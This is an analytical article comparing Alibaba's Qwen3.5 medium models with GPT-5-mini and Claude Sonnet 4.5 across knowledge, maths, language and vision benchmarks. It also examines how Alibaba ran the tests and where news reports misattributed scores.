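# Qwen3.5 medium models compared with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5

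## What did Alibaba release, and what were the rival models?

On 24 February 2026, the Chinese technology company Alibaba released four medium-sized AI models in its Qwen3.5 family, along with scores on about eighty tests of language, coding, tool use and vision. According to Zhang and Xing's *Alibaba Expands Qwen Open Source Push with Three New Mid-Size Models*, the company claimed that the new models outperformed its own larger flagships of the previous generation and did significantly better than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. News reports such as VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3.5 medium models offer Sonnet 4.5 performance* said they also beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence for that is more limited, because Alibaba's detailed tables include GPT-5-mini on both language and vision but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on vision. The results also vary by task. The Qwen models lead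 widely on many image tests, but the largest of them only ties GPT-5-mini on a standard test of repairing software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still better at operating a desktop computer.

### The four Qwen models

Qwen is the name of both the models and the Alibaba team that builds them. The medium Qwen3.5 models are Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-Flash (from here on 122B, 27B, 35B and Flash). They are "medium" relative to the rest of Alibaba's range, which includes a much larger Qwen3.5 model released on 16 February and four small ones released on 2 March, according to the team's release log (Qwen, 2026).

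The numbers in the names count parameters, the values that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and it produces an answer one token at a time, with a fresh calculation for each. A dense model uses all its parameters in every one of those calculations. A mixture of experts uses only a few of its many sub-networks, and the parameters that take part in producing a given token are its active parameters. "A10B" therefore means 10 billion active parameters out of a total of 122 billion. (The exact total in NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B* (2026) is nearer 125 billion.)

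According to the model card reproduced in DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, each expert layer in the 35B model has 256 sub-networks. For each token, the model uses eight of them plus one shared expert, so about 3 billion parameters are active at a time. The 27B model is dense.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Design | Standard context, in tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122B | 122 billion | 10 billion | mixture of experts | 262,144 | open |
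| 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | dense | 262,144 | open |
| 35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | mixture of experts | 262,144 | open |
| Flash | hosted version of 35B | hosted version of 35B | mixture of experts | 1,000,000 | closed |

27B has the fewest total parameters of the three open models, but it uses nine times as many parameters per token as 35B and 2.7 times as many as 122B. It still needs the least memory, because a computer normally has to hold all the experts in the other two models, even though each token passes through only a few. VentureBeat matched 35B to a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory and 122B to a server card with 80. Those pairings make sense if the parameters are compressed to four bits (half a byte) each. The weights then take up roughly 17.5 and 61 gigabytes, not counting memory for the text the model is working on.

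More active parameters do seem to help. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.5-35b-a3b* rates 35B's overall performance as "comparable" to 27B's, but the article *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, which reviewed Alibaba's own results, found 35B generally behind both 27B and 122B. Total size matters too, since the same article found that 122B generally outperformed 27B, which has more active parameters. According to GMT8 Press (2026), Alibaba said in its launch announcement that 35B had surpassed Qwen3-235B-A22B, an older model with 22 billion active parameters. The company took this as proof that architecture, data quality and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) matter more than adding parameters. The older model does trail 35B in most rows of the tables, but on C-Eval, a test built from Chinese exam questions, it scores 92.1 and 35B scores 90.2.

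All four models accept text, images and video, and answer in text. The context length in the table is how much material a model can handle at once, counting both its input and its output. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 122B A10B* equates 262,000 tokens with about 393 A4 pages of ordinary type. Qwen's model card explains how to extend the open models to 1,010,000 tokens by rescaling how they encode the position of each word. It warns that in the common open-source tools this can hurt performance on shorter texts, so the longer setting is best kept for jobs that need it.

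Alibaba published the weights (the trained parameters) of three of the models, so anyone with the hardware can download and run them. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* explains that their Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Flash, however, runs only on Alibaba's servers. The 35B model card describes it as the hosted version "corresponding to" 35B, with extra production features including official built-in tools and the million-token context, which Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.5-flash* also lists.

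That wording allows for differences between Flash and 35B. Alibaba's model-card tables have columns for 122B, 27B and 35B but not for Flash, so any estimate of Flash's quality has to start from 35B's scores. Those scores are probably a close guide to how Flash answers a plain question, and a looser one when it uses its built-in tools.

### GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers in three sizes on 7 August 2025, and GPT-5-mini is the middle one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) presented the smaller sizes as a way to trade performance against cost and speed. The product page, *GPT-5 mini*, recommends the model for high volumes of well-defined tasks and precise prompts. Its context window is 400,000 tokens, longer than the standard setting of the open Qwen models and shorter than Flash's. OpenAI has since deprecated it and points new users to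 a later model.

GPT-5-mini's product page lists text and images as inputs and rules out video, yet Alibaba's tables include video scores for the model. Testers probably cut each clip into still frames. OpenAI notes that its own result for the model on VideoMMMU, a test of learning from instructional videos, used at most 256 frames. Qwen models take the video file itself, and their serving software samples the frames.

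Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, the same day Nolan (2025) reported it in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*. According to *Claude Levels Up*, Sonnet is the company's mid-size line, between the cheaper Haiku and the more expensive Opus. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic called it the best coding model in the world and the strongest for building agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Anthropic also reported that the model had stayed focused on complex work for more than 30 hours. The company put little emphasis on image understanding, so a comparison limited to vision tests mostly leaves out the abilities it was promoting. The main exception is computer use, which Alibaba counts as vision because the model works from screenshots.

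Per token, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost twelve times as much as GPT-5-mini for input and seven and a half times as much for output. GPT-5-mini was built to be cheap, while developers paid the higher price for Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly to write software. Saying that a Qwen model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 across the board would therefore be a much larger claim than saying it beat GPT-5-mini.

Price is the only firm basis for sorting the models into classes, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how many parameters its model has. No published figure supports VentureBeat's description of the American models as "similarly-sized". The rivals may be larger or smaller than 122B, and GPT-5-mini may well be a mixture-of-experts model that also has a modest active parameter count. Without the rivals' parameter counts, nobody outside the two companies can say whether the Qwen models perform better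 per parameter. Alibaba's efficiency argument is based on comparing the new models with its own older ones, whose sizes it published.

The Anthropic model in Alibaba's comparison was also out of date by the time the results appeared. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* dates the model's successor to 17 February 2026, a week before the Qwen release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the price stayed the same, and users in the company's early testing of its coding tool preferred the new model to Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time. That figure covers only coding, so it doesn't show how much the vision scores would have changed. A week is a short time to rerun dozens of tests, and Alibaba may have finished its table before Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out. But someone comparing the two companies' models on 24 February would have been choosing between Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet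 4.6, so a win over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right, but a few tests use another scale, such as CodeForces, where Alibaba reports ratings of around 2,000 like those used in competitive programming. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test on which 122B and GPT-5-mini tie, has 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a change that fixes it.

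With 500 problems, each one is worth 0.2 of a percentage point. Alibaba reports 72.4 for 27B and 72.0 for GPT-5-mini, a difference of two problems. If one thinks of the 500 as a sample from all the faults that the test might have included, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{500}} \approx 0.02,$$

or about two percentage points. Because both models face the same problems, the uncertainty in the gap between them is somewhat smaller than two independent samples would give, but nowhere near small enough to make 0.4 of a point meaningful. Gaps of ten or twenty points, which also occur in Alibaba's tables, are another matter. For those, sampling error is seldom the main worry, and the conditions of the test matter more.

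One such condition is the reasoning mode, a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Because each new token depends on those already written, the model can work through a problem in stages. This uses more tokens, and so takes more time and money. The Qwen3.5 models reason by default, but users can switch this off. On Alibaba's own service, the reasoning for a single question can run to 81,920 tokens, which is more than 120 pages at Artificial Analysis' conversion rate.

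GPT-5-mini has four levels of reasoning (minimal, low, medium and high) rather than a simple on-off switch, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. He notes that the invisible reasoning counts towards the model's output limit. The level matters more for some tasks than others. OpenAI found that for GPT-5, the larger model, reasoning above the low level added little to simple retrieval from long documents but several percentage points on a test of interpreting scientific charts. A results table that lists only "GPT-5-mini" without the level is therefore incomplete, because a tester who picked a low level could make the model look weaker than it is.

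Results on agentic tests also depend on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to the computer it is using. Anthropic describes OSWorld, for example, as hundreds of tasks in real programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice on a simulated computer. The model has to complete them by clicking and typing. The scaffold sends the model a picture of the screen, turns its reply into an action such as a mouse movement, and repeats this until the task is finished or the steps run out. It also determines which tools the model has and how much of the earlier work stays in its context, and a poor choice on either point can make a capable model fail.

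In Alibaba's web-search tests, most of the search agents used what Qwen calls context folding, in which the scaffold deleted older search results once the total reached a set length. A different rule might have kept a page that the model needed later, or filled the context with useless material. Such choices also don't help every model equally. OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified run for GPT-5 used a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and OpenAI reported that the same prompt did not help its older model o3.

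On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the same 27B model scores 24.3 when it only reasons and 48.5 when it can also use tools. GPT-5-mini goes from 19.4 to 35.8, so Qwen's lead grows from about 5 points to nearly 13. The lead may have grown partly because 27B is better at searching and at using what it finds, and partly because the scaffold suited it better. The scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

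## Which results did Alibaba publish, and did news reports read them correctly?

Alibaba published its detailed results in the model cards, the documents that accompany the weights of each open model, and posted a shorter selection as a bar chart at launch. In the cards' tables, all three open Qwen models are ahead of GPT-5-mini on most tests and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nearly every image and video test where Claude has a score. News reports described these results correctly, but some also claimed that the Qwen models beat Claude in language and coding, where Alibaba published no scores for Claude, and some attributed scores to the wrong model.

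### What the two tables contain

Qwen's model card for 27B has a language table with 37 rows and a vision table with 45. The 35B card on Hugging Face has the same tables and figures, so a typo in one card is unlikely to have caused the conflicts with news reports.

Both tables have columns for 122B, 27B, 35B and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's column heading gives the version date, 7 August 2025, but no reasoning level. The language table also includes gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights, and Alibaba's older Qwen3-235B-A22B. The vision table replaces these two with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, the image-reading version of the older Qwen model, probably because gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-A22B handle only text.

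| Table | Test group | Rows | Rows with a GPT-5-mini score | Rows with a Claude Sonnet 4.5 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Knowledge | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Language | Instruction following | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Language | Long context | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Language | Science, maths and reasoning | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Language | Coding | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Language | General agent | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Language | Search agent | 5 | 5 | 0 |
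| Language | Multilingualism | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Vision | Science, maths and puzzles | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Vision | General questions about images | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Vision | Text recognition and documents | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Vision | Spatial intelligence | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Vision | Video | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Vision | Visual agent | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Vision | Tool calling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vision | Medical images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
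| Both | Total | 82 | 72 | 36 |

The three Qwen3.5 columns are complete, but other models' columns have empty cells. Alibaba explains in a footnote that an empty cell means a score is "not yet available or not applicable", but doesn't specify which. Eight of the vision rows have no score for either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five of those are spatial tests that ask for the exact position of objects, and the two models may not give coordinates in the required form. GPT-5-mini's missing scores in the visual agent group matter more, because readers can't compare its ability to operate a screen with Qwen's.

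Since Flash has no column, an article that says how "the four models" scored is really about three of them.

Alibaba left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of the language table, although it had compared its much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with Claude Opus 4.5 on both language and vision. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* reports that the larger model beat at least one of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on various language tasks, but generally not all three. Alibaba doesn't explain in the card why it treated the medium models differently. Perhaps it saw gpt-oss-120b, another open model of similar total size to 122B, as the more natural rival. It may also have preferred not to publish a coding comparison with a model that Anthropic sold mainly for coding. Nothing in the tables favours either explanation.

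Alibaba's vision table for a later model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, lists the same Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores of 79.6 on MMMU and 68.4 on MMMU-Pro (two tests of college-level questions with images), according to a copy of the results on GitHub. Alibaba seems to have reused these scores rather than run the tests again.

### How often the Qwen models won

The table below counts the rows where a Qwen model scored higher than a rival, excluding rows where the rival has no score.

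| Model | Wins over Claude Sonnet 4.5, vision (36 rows) | Wins over GPT-5-mini, language (37 rows) | Wins over GPT-5-mini, vision (35 rows) | Wins over GPT-5-mini, both tables (72 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122B | 35 | 29, plus a tie | 34 | 63, plus a tie |
| 27B | 34 | 29 | 33 | 62 |
| 35B | 35 | 23 | 34 | 57 |

All three Qwen models score below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, the desktop test. The 27B model also scores below it on SimpleVQA, a set of short factual questions about images.

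On three vision rows (BabyVision, TIR-Bench and V*), each Qwen model has two scores, "with CI" and "without CI", while each rival has only one. CI is presumably a code interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs as it works on an image. The Qwen models win all three rows with either score, so the choice of score doesn't change the number of wins.

*Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* puts 35B ahead of GPT-5-mini on 58 of 74 tests (78%), rather than 57 of 72 (79%). Counting the double-scored rows twice doesn't explain the difference, since that would give 60 of 75, but the percentages are so close that it hardly matters.

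The combined percentage hides a large difference between the two tables. 35B beats GPT-5-mini on 97% of the shared vision rows but only 62% of the language rows. Of its 14 losses on language, five are in the multilingual group and four are in coding. All three Qwen models beat GPT-5-mini on all nine tests of tool use and web search.

A simple count also gives a lead of 0.3 points the same weight as a lead of 30. A rough check is to drop every result where the gap is two points or less, which is about the standard error on a test of 500 problems. CodeForces stays in because it uses ratings, and GPT-5-mini leads all three Qwen models there by at least 60 rating points. Against GPT-5-mini, 122B then has 58 wins and two losses, 27B has 57 wins and two losses, and 35B has 52 wins and ten losses. Most of the losses for 122B and 27B were therefore close to ties. 35B has some clearer losses, the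 largest being 9.5 points on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents.

122B leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by at least four points on each of the 35 rows it wins. Sampling error can't plausibly explain these leads, though unequal test conditions could.

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have scores on 34 of the vision rows in Alibaba's results. Qwen3.5's 122B and 35B models each beat both of them on 33 of those rows, and the 27B model does so on 32. These are the results that support a claim of beating both models, and they cover only images and video.

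However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not a strong model on this selection of tests. GPT-5-mini, which costs a small fraction as much, also beats it on 21 of those 34 rows. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which is older than Qwen3.5, beats it on 28 of 36 and ties on one.

I would also be wrong to treat the 82 rows as 82 independent tests.

Several of the tests come in closely related pairs, such as VideoMME with and without subtitles, or BrowseComp in English and in Chinese, and a model that does well on one of a pair will usually do well on the other. Alibaba also chose which tests to include. It included 15 rows on which 35B loses to GPT-5-mini, but a selection with more translation and competitive programming would have produced fewer wins for 35B.

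GMT8 Press reported that 35B had surpassed Alibaba's own older models. The tables support this overall, with clear exceptions. 35B scores higher than Qwen3-235B-A22B on 20 of the 30 language rows they share, and higher than Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B on 37 of the 45 vision rows they share. But on the Chinese half of FullStackBench, a coding test, Qwen3-235B-A22B leads by 8.1 points.

In *Qwen3.5 family*, Winkler goes further and finds that each new model beats its counterpart in the previous generation on every benchmark. This finding doesn't apply to a comparison between the 35B and the far larger 235B models.

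### Who ran the tests

The results came from Alibaba, although VentureBeat wrote that the Qwen models did well on "third-party benchmark tests". That phrase is accurate if it means that people outside Alibaba wrote the tests, as they did for well-known ones such as SWE-bench Verified, but a reader could easily think that outsiders also ran them. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* labels the results "Tested by Alibaba", and VentureBeat credits the accompanying chart to the company.

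Alibaba's footnotes show that it ran at least some of the rivals' tests itself. On MathVision, a set of maths problems with diagrams, it gave its own models one fixed prompt, but ran the other models with and without a particular answer format and reported the higher score. For most rows, Alibaba doesn't say whether it measured a rival's score itself or took it from the rival's developer.

Some of the tests also differ from the versions that outsiders published. Alibaba used its own set of problems for CodeForces and a harder subset of the translation test WMT24++. In TAU2-Bench, where the model acts as a customer service agent, it applied Anthropic's proposed corrections to the airline tasks. There are sensible reasons for such changes, but a CodeForces rating from another company's announcement, for example, isn't comparable with the ratings in this table.

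### Where the news reports went wrong

The reports closest to Alibaba's own wording, by Zhang and Xing and by GMT8 Press, don't mention Claude. GMT8 Press's only comparison with outside rivals is the company's statement that 122B and 27B narrow the gap to the most advanced models. VentureBeat and The Decoder both named Sonnet 4.5 in their headlines, and VentureBeat promised "Sonnet 4.5 performance on local computers" in its headline. Both articles reproduced Alibaba's launch chart, so they may have taken the comparison from there.

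VentureBeat cited MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, and MMMU-Pro as examples of tests on which 35B beat both American models. It was right about MMMU-Pro, where 35B scores 75.1, against 68.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 67.3 for GPT-5-mini. On MMMLU, however, GPT-5-mini leads 35B by 86.2 to 85.2, and Claude has no score. The larger 122B does beat GPT-5-mini on MMMLU, with 86.7.

The Decoder's article contains nine scores. The five that it gives to 122B all match the card. The four that it gives to the American models all conflict with it:

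| Test | Score in the article | Same model's score in the card | Where the article's figure appears in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (competition maths) | GPT-5-mini, 92.0 | 89.2 | 27B's score |
| MMMLU | GPT-5-mini, 90.0 | 86.2 | no model's MMMLU score |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 49.4 | none | 122B's score |
| ERQA (embodied reasoning) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64.7 | 45.0 | close to 35B's 64.8 |

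These differences reverse some of the article's conclusions. The Decoder wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly outperformed every Qwen model at terminal coding and embodied reasoning. In the card, all three Qwen models beat Claude on ERQA by more than 15 points, and the card gives no Claude result on Terminal-Bench 2. The article also said GPT-5-mini led in maths, but 122B and 27B both score higher on HMMT.

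Digital Applied's *Qwen 3.5 Medium Models* (2026), a guide by a marketing agency, contains a different mix-up. None of the twelve scores it lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Claude's score in Alibaba's tables. Nine belong to gpt-oss-120b, including a 62.0 on SWE-bench Verified that makes Claude look ten points worse than GPT-5-mini at repairing software. The other three match the scores of Qwen3-235B-A22B, 27B and GPT-5-mini. As a result, one of the two articles gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 49.4 on Terminal-Bench 2 and the other gives it 18.7, although Alibaba had published no Claude score on that benchmark.

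The guide's error may have come from merging the card's language and vision tables by column position. The second column of scores belongs to gpt-oss-120b in the language table and to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the vision table, so merging them this way would put gpt-oss-120b's language scores under Claude's name. A chart that showed language and vision results side by side might have caused the same mistake if it used the same colour for both models.

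The Decoder's errors look more like confusion between neighbouring bars, because three of its four figures equal or nearly equal a Qwen model's score on the same test. The fourth, 90.0 on MMMLU, is gpt-oss-120b's score on HMMT. Alternatively, the chart itself may have had a wrong label or a different number. Ullah's article on the launch picked out many of the same tests as The Decoder (HMMT, OmniDocBench, web search and embodied reasoning), which suggests that both drew on the same short selection.

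A small discrepancy suggests that the chart and the card didn't match exactly. The Decoder and Digital Applied both print 64.7 for ERQA, where the card has 64.8. A raw score of 64.75 could round to either number, so the difference needn't reflect a second test run. Digital Applied gives the 64.7 to 35B, which makes it more likely that The Decoder printed 35B's score under the wrong name, but doesn't show whether the chart was wrong or was misread. For any disputed figure the card is the safer source, because it names the model above each column in text and the copies for 27B and 35B agree.

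## How did the models compare on knowledge, reasoning and languages?

On text tests, the Qwen models' clearest advantage over GPT-5-mini is on academic questions, where 122B leads by 3 to 8.5 points (the first four rows of the table below). GPT-5-mini leads on translation and on one of two long-document tests, and it also beats 35B on several instruction-following and language tests. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from separate test runs. Compared with those figures, the Qwen models are slightly ahead on science questions and behind on exam questions in languages other than English.

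| Test | Content | GPT-5-mini | 122B | 27B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in 14 subjects | 83.7 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 85.3 |
| SuperGPQA | exam questions in 285 graduate fields | 58.6 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate biology, physics and chemistry | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | very hard academic questions | 19.4 | 25.3 | 24.3 | 22.4 |
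| HMMT February 2025 | competition maths | 89.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 89.0 |
| HMMT November 2025 | competition maths | 84.2 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 89.2 |
| IFBench | obeying exact instructions | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 70.2 |
| MultiChallenge | using earlier parts of a conversation | 59.0 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 68.0 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 58.5 |
| MMMLU | exam questions translated from English | 86.2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
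| PolyMATH | maths problems in many languages | 67.3 | 68.9 | 71.2 | 64.4 |
| WMT24++ | translation | 80.7 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 76.3 |

All these scores come from the model card by Qwen.

### Exam questions and science

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, an older set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. To build it, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran eight small models on the old questions and removed 5,886 that more than four of the models got right. They then added new questions and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong answers, so most of the 12,032 questions in the final set have ten options. The model being tested reasons in writing and ends by naming a letter, which a program extracts and checks.

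More options make lucky guesses rarer. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $m$ options on the rest, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

On a test with $m$ options per question, the gap in scores is therefore $(m-1)/m$ times the gap in knowledge. This understates the gap in knowledge by a quarter with four options and by a tenth with ten. The formula is only a rough guide because models rule out some options before they guess.

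GPQA Diamond questions have four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions of the full GPQA set to be hard to answer with a web search. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right after spending more than half an hour on each question with unrestricted web access, and experts in the right field got 65%. The 198 Diamond questions are those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

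The 122B model leads GPT-5-mini by 3.8 points on GPQA Diamond and 3.0 on MMLU-Pro. Correcting for guessing widens the leads to about 5.1 and 3.4 points. Alibaba doesn't seem to have understated GPT-5-mini's score on GPQA Diamond, because OpenAI's own figure, with reasoning set to high, is half a point lower.

The 35B model's leads are smaller, at 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.6 on MMLU-Pro. Wang and colleagues tried 24 prompt wordings on MMLU-Pro and found that models' scores varied by about two points, so 35B's lead there could depend on the prompt.

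The Qwen models have much larger leads on SuperGPQA, from 4.8 points for 35B to 8.5 for 122B. The test covers fields that most tests leave out, such as light industry and agriculture, but 77% of its 26,529 questions are in science, engineering and medicine. Each question has 9.67 answer options on average, and about 42% of the questions need a calculation.

The Qwen models may have benefited from how the test's questions were collected. According to *SuperGPQA* (2025), experts chose source material from textbooks and websites, and students, mainly at top Chinese universities, rewrote it as multiple-choice questions and translated it into English where necessary. Training data with a lot of Chinese educational material might include some of the originals. The Qwen models also lead GPT-5-mini by 8 to 10 points on the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval.

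But American models don't generally do badly on SuperGPQA. Qwen's card for its largest Qwen3.5 model lists scores of 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 70.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 70.4 for the Qwen model and 67.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second explanation is that GPT-5-mini knows less about obscure subjects, as one might expect of the smaller version of a model. The two explanations could both be true, and the scores can't show how much each contributes.

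On MMLU-Redux, another test derived from MMLU, all four models score between 93.2 and 94.0. Scores this high leave little room to measure differences in their knowledge.

*Humanity's Last Exam* has the opposite problem. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected its questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts and first tried each one on several leading models. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers, and 2,500 were published. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The rest need an exact short answer, which another AI model checks against the known answer.

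Low scores are partly a result of that selection, so 25.3 for 122B doesn't mean that it would fail three quarters of ordinary academic questions. Its 5.9-point lead over GPT-5-mini amounts to about 150 questions on the full set. The number may be a little lower in Alibaba's run, which appears to have left out the around 14% of questions that come with an image, since the same row includes scores for two text-only models.

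### Competition maths

HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a high-school contest that *USA* (2026) describes as highly competitive. That paper uses the February 2026 contest as prepared by MathArena, a benchmark project. MathArena copied the problems from the official documents and checked the copies by hand. Alibaba used the February and November 2025 contests but doesn't say who copied the problems.

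The four models score within three points of each other on the February problems. On the November problems, GPT-5-mini's score is five points lower, while the Qwen models' scores barely change, so the Qwen models lead it by 5 to 6 points. A contest has only a few dozen problems, so five points amounts to one or two problems.

However, the Qwen models could have been trained on the November contest problems, because Alibaba released them three months after the contest. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini in August 2025, before the contest took place, so its training data could not have included them.

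The older models' scores in the same table make this explanation less likely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also from August 2025, scores 90.0 on both contests, and Qwen3-235B-A22B rises from 85.1 to 89.5. Evidently, a model could do as well as the new Qwen models on the November contest without having seen the problems.

Still, such leaks happen even when a developer tries to prevent them. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that reworded questions from AIME, another school maths contest, stayed in its training data despite several rounds of filtering. On one of these questions, the model's working ended with the sum of 27,903 and 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. Alibaba's card doesn't describe any check for leaked questions, so the maths scores are weaker evidence of reasoning than they appear.

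### Instructions and long documents

IFBench tests whether a response obeys precise instructions. In Alibaba's figures, 122B and 27B are roughly level with GPT-5-mini, leading it by 0.7 and 1.1 points, and 35B is 5.2 points behind it. Design for Online's *Qwen* reports that Artificial Analysis got 75.7 for 122B, which would cut its lead over Alibaba's score for GPT-5-mini to 0.3 points.

An older instruction test, IFEval, gives a similar picture. 27B scores 95.0, GPT-5-mini 93.9, 122B 93.4 and 35B 91.9.

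MultiChallenge tests whether a model makes proper use of what came up earlier in a conversation, and all three Qwen models lead on it by 1 to 2.5 points. The scores depend heavily on which model grades the responses. The default grader is GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that OpenAI found often grades responses wrongly. When OpenAI used o3-mini, which it found more accurate, GPT-5-mini scored 62.3, higher than any Qwen model in Alibaba's table. Alibaba doesn't say which grader it used, and a better one might have raised the Qwen scores too. The results therefore show only that the three Qwen models and GPT-5-mini are close.

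Alibaba reports two long-document tests, which rank the models differently. GPT-5-mini leads on AA-LCR, by about one point over 122B, two over 27B and 9.5 over 35B. On LongBench v2 it comes last with 56.8, against 60.2 for 122B, 60.6 for 27B and 59.0 for 35B. The only large gap in either test is 35B's deficit on AA-LCR. That is a reason to avoid 35B for reasoning across long reports, but the results give little reason to prefer GPT-5-mini to 122B.

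### Languages other than English

MMMLU is MMLU's test set of 14,042 questions translated into 14 languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba (*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, 2026). The four models score within 1.5 points of each other. 122B scores half a point higher than GPT-5-mini, and 27B and 35B score slightly lower than GPT-5-mini, so VentureBeat was wrong to list MMMLU among 35B's wins.

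The models differ more on harder questions. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro that Alibaba ran in 29 languages, 122B and 27B both scored 82.2, 35B scored 81.0 and GPT-5-mini scored 78.5. GPT-5-mini scored 5.2 points lower than on the English MMLU-Pro, while the Qwen models scored 3.9 to 4.5 points lower, so their lead on academic questions is slightly larger outside English.

On the translation benchmark WMT24++, GPT-5-mini leads 122B by 2.4 points, 27B by 3.1 and 35B by 4.4. A separate AI model, XCOMET-XXL, rates the quality of each translation, so the scores are average ratings rather than percentages of correct answers. Alibaba used a harder subset of the test covering 55 languages. Qwen advertises support for 201 languages and dialects, but GPT-5-mini still translates better on this test.

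A larger Qwen model wouldn't have closed the gap. The 397-billion-parameter model, whose card describes the same test set-up, scores 78.9, only 0.6 more than 122B. The best score on that card is Gemini 3 Pro's 80.7, the same as GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5.2, a later full-size OpenAI model, gets 78.8, less than GPT-5-mini, even though it is far ahead of GPT-5-mini on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Skill at translation, or at least at scoring well on XCOMET-XXL, therefore seems to have little to do with the abilities those tests measure.

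PolyMATH's scores are harder to interpret. The 27B model leads GPT-5-mini by 3.9 points, and the 35B trails it by 2.9. In Qwen's other card, Kimi K2.5, a very large Chinese model, scores 95.4 on the February HMMT problems but only 43.1 on PolyMATH. GPT-5.2 scores 99.4 and 62.5 on the same two tests. The difficulty of the maths probably doesn't fully explain such low PolyMATH scores from models this good at maths. They may have lost points because of the language or format of their answers, and GPT-5-mini may have too.

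On the remaining multilingual tests, the Qwen models lead GPT-5-mini by 5 to 7 points on NOVA-63 and by 1 to 3 on MAXIFE. Only 122B beats GPT-5-mini on INCLUDE. GPT-5-mini beats all three Qwen models on Global PIQA, though it leads 122B by only 0.1 points.

### 27B against the two mixture-of-experts models

The language table has 21 rows on knowledge, reasoning, instructions, long documents and languages. 122B beats 27B on 14 of them, loses on six and ties on one. The two never differ by more than 2.3 points, so they are about equally good for most purposes.

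The two models' wins follow a faint pattern. 122B leads on all four knowledge tests, on GPQA Diamond and on Humanity's Last Exam. 27B leads on three of the tests of following instructions (IFEval, IFBench and the multilingual MAXIFE), on PolyMATH and on the February HMMT problems. This may be because storing facts takes parameters, and 122B has more in total, while working through constraints or a proof depends more on the computation per token, and 27B does more of that. This is only a guess, because the gaps are so small.

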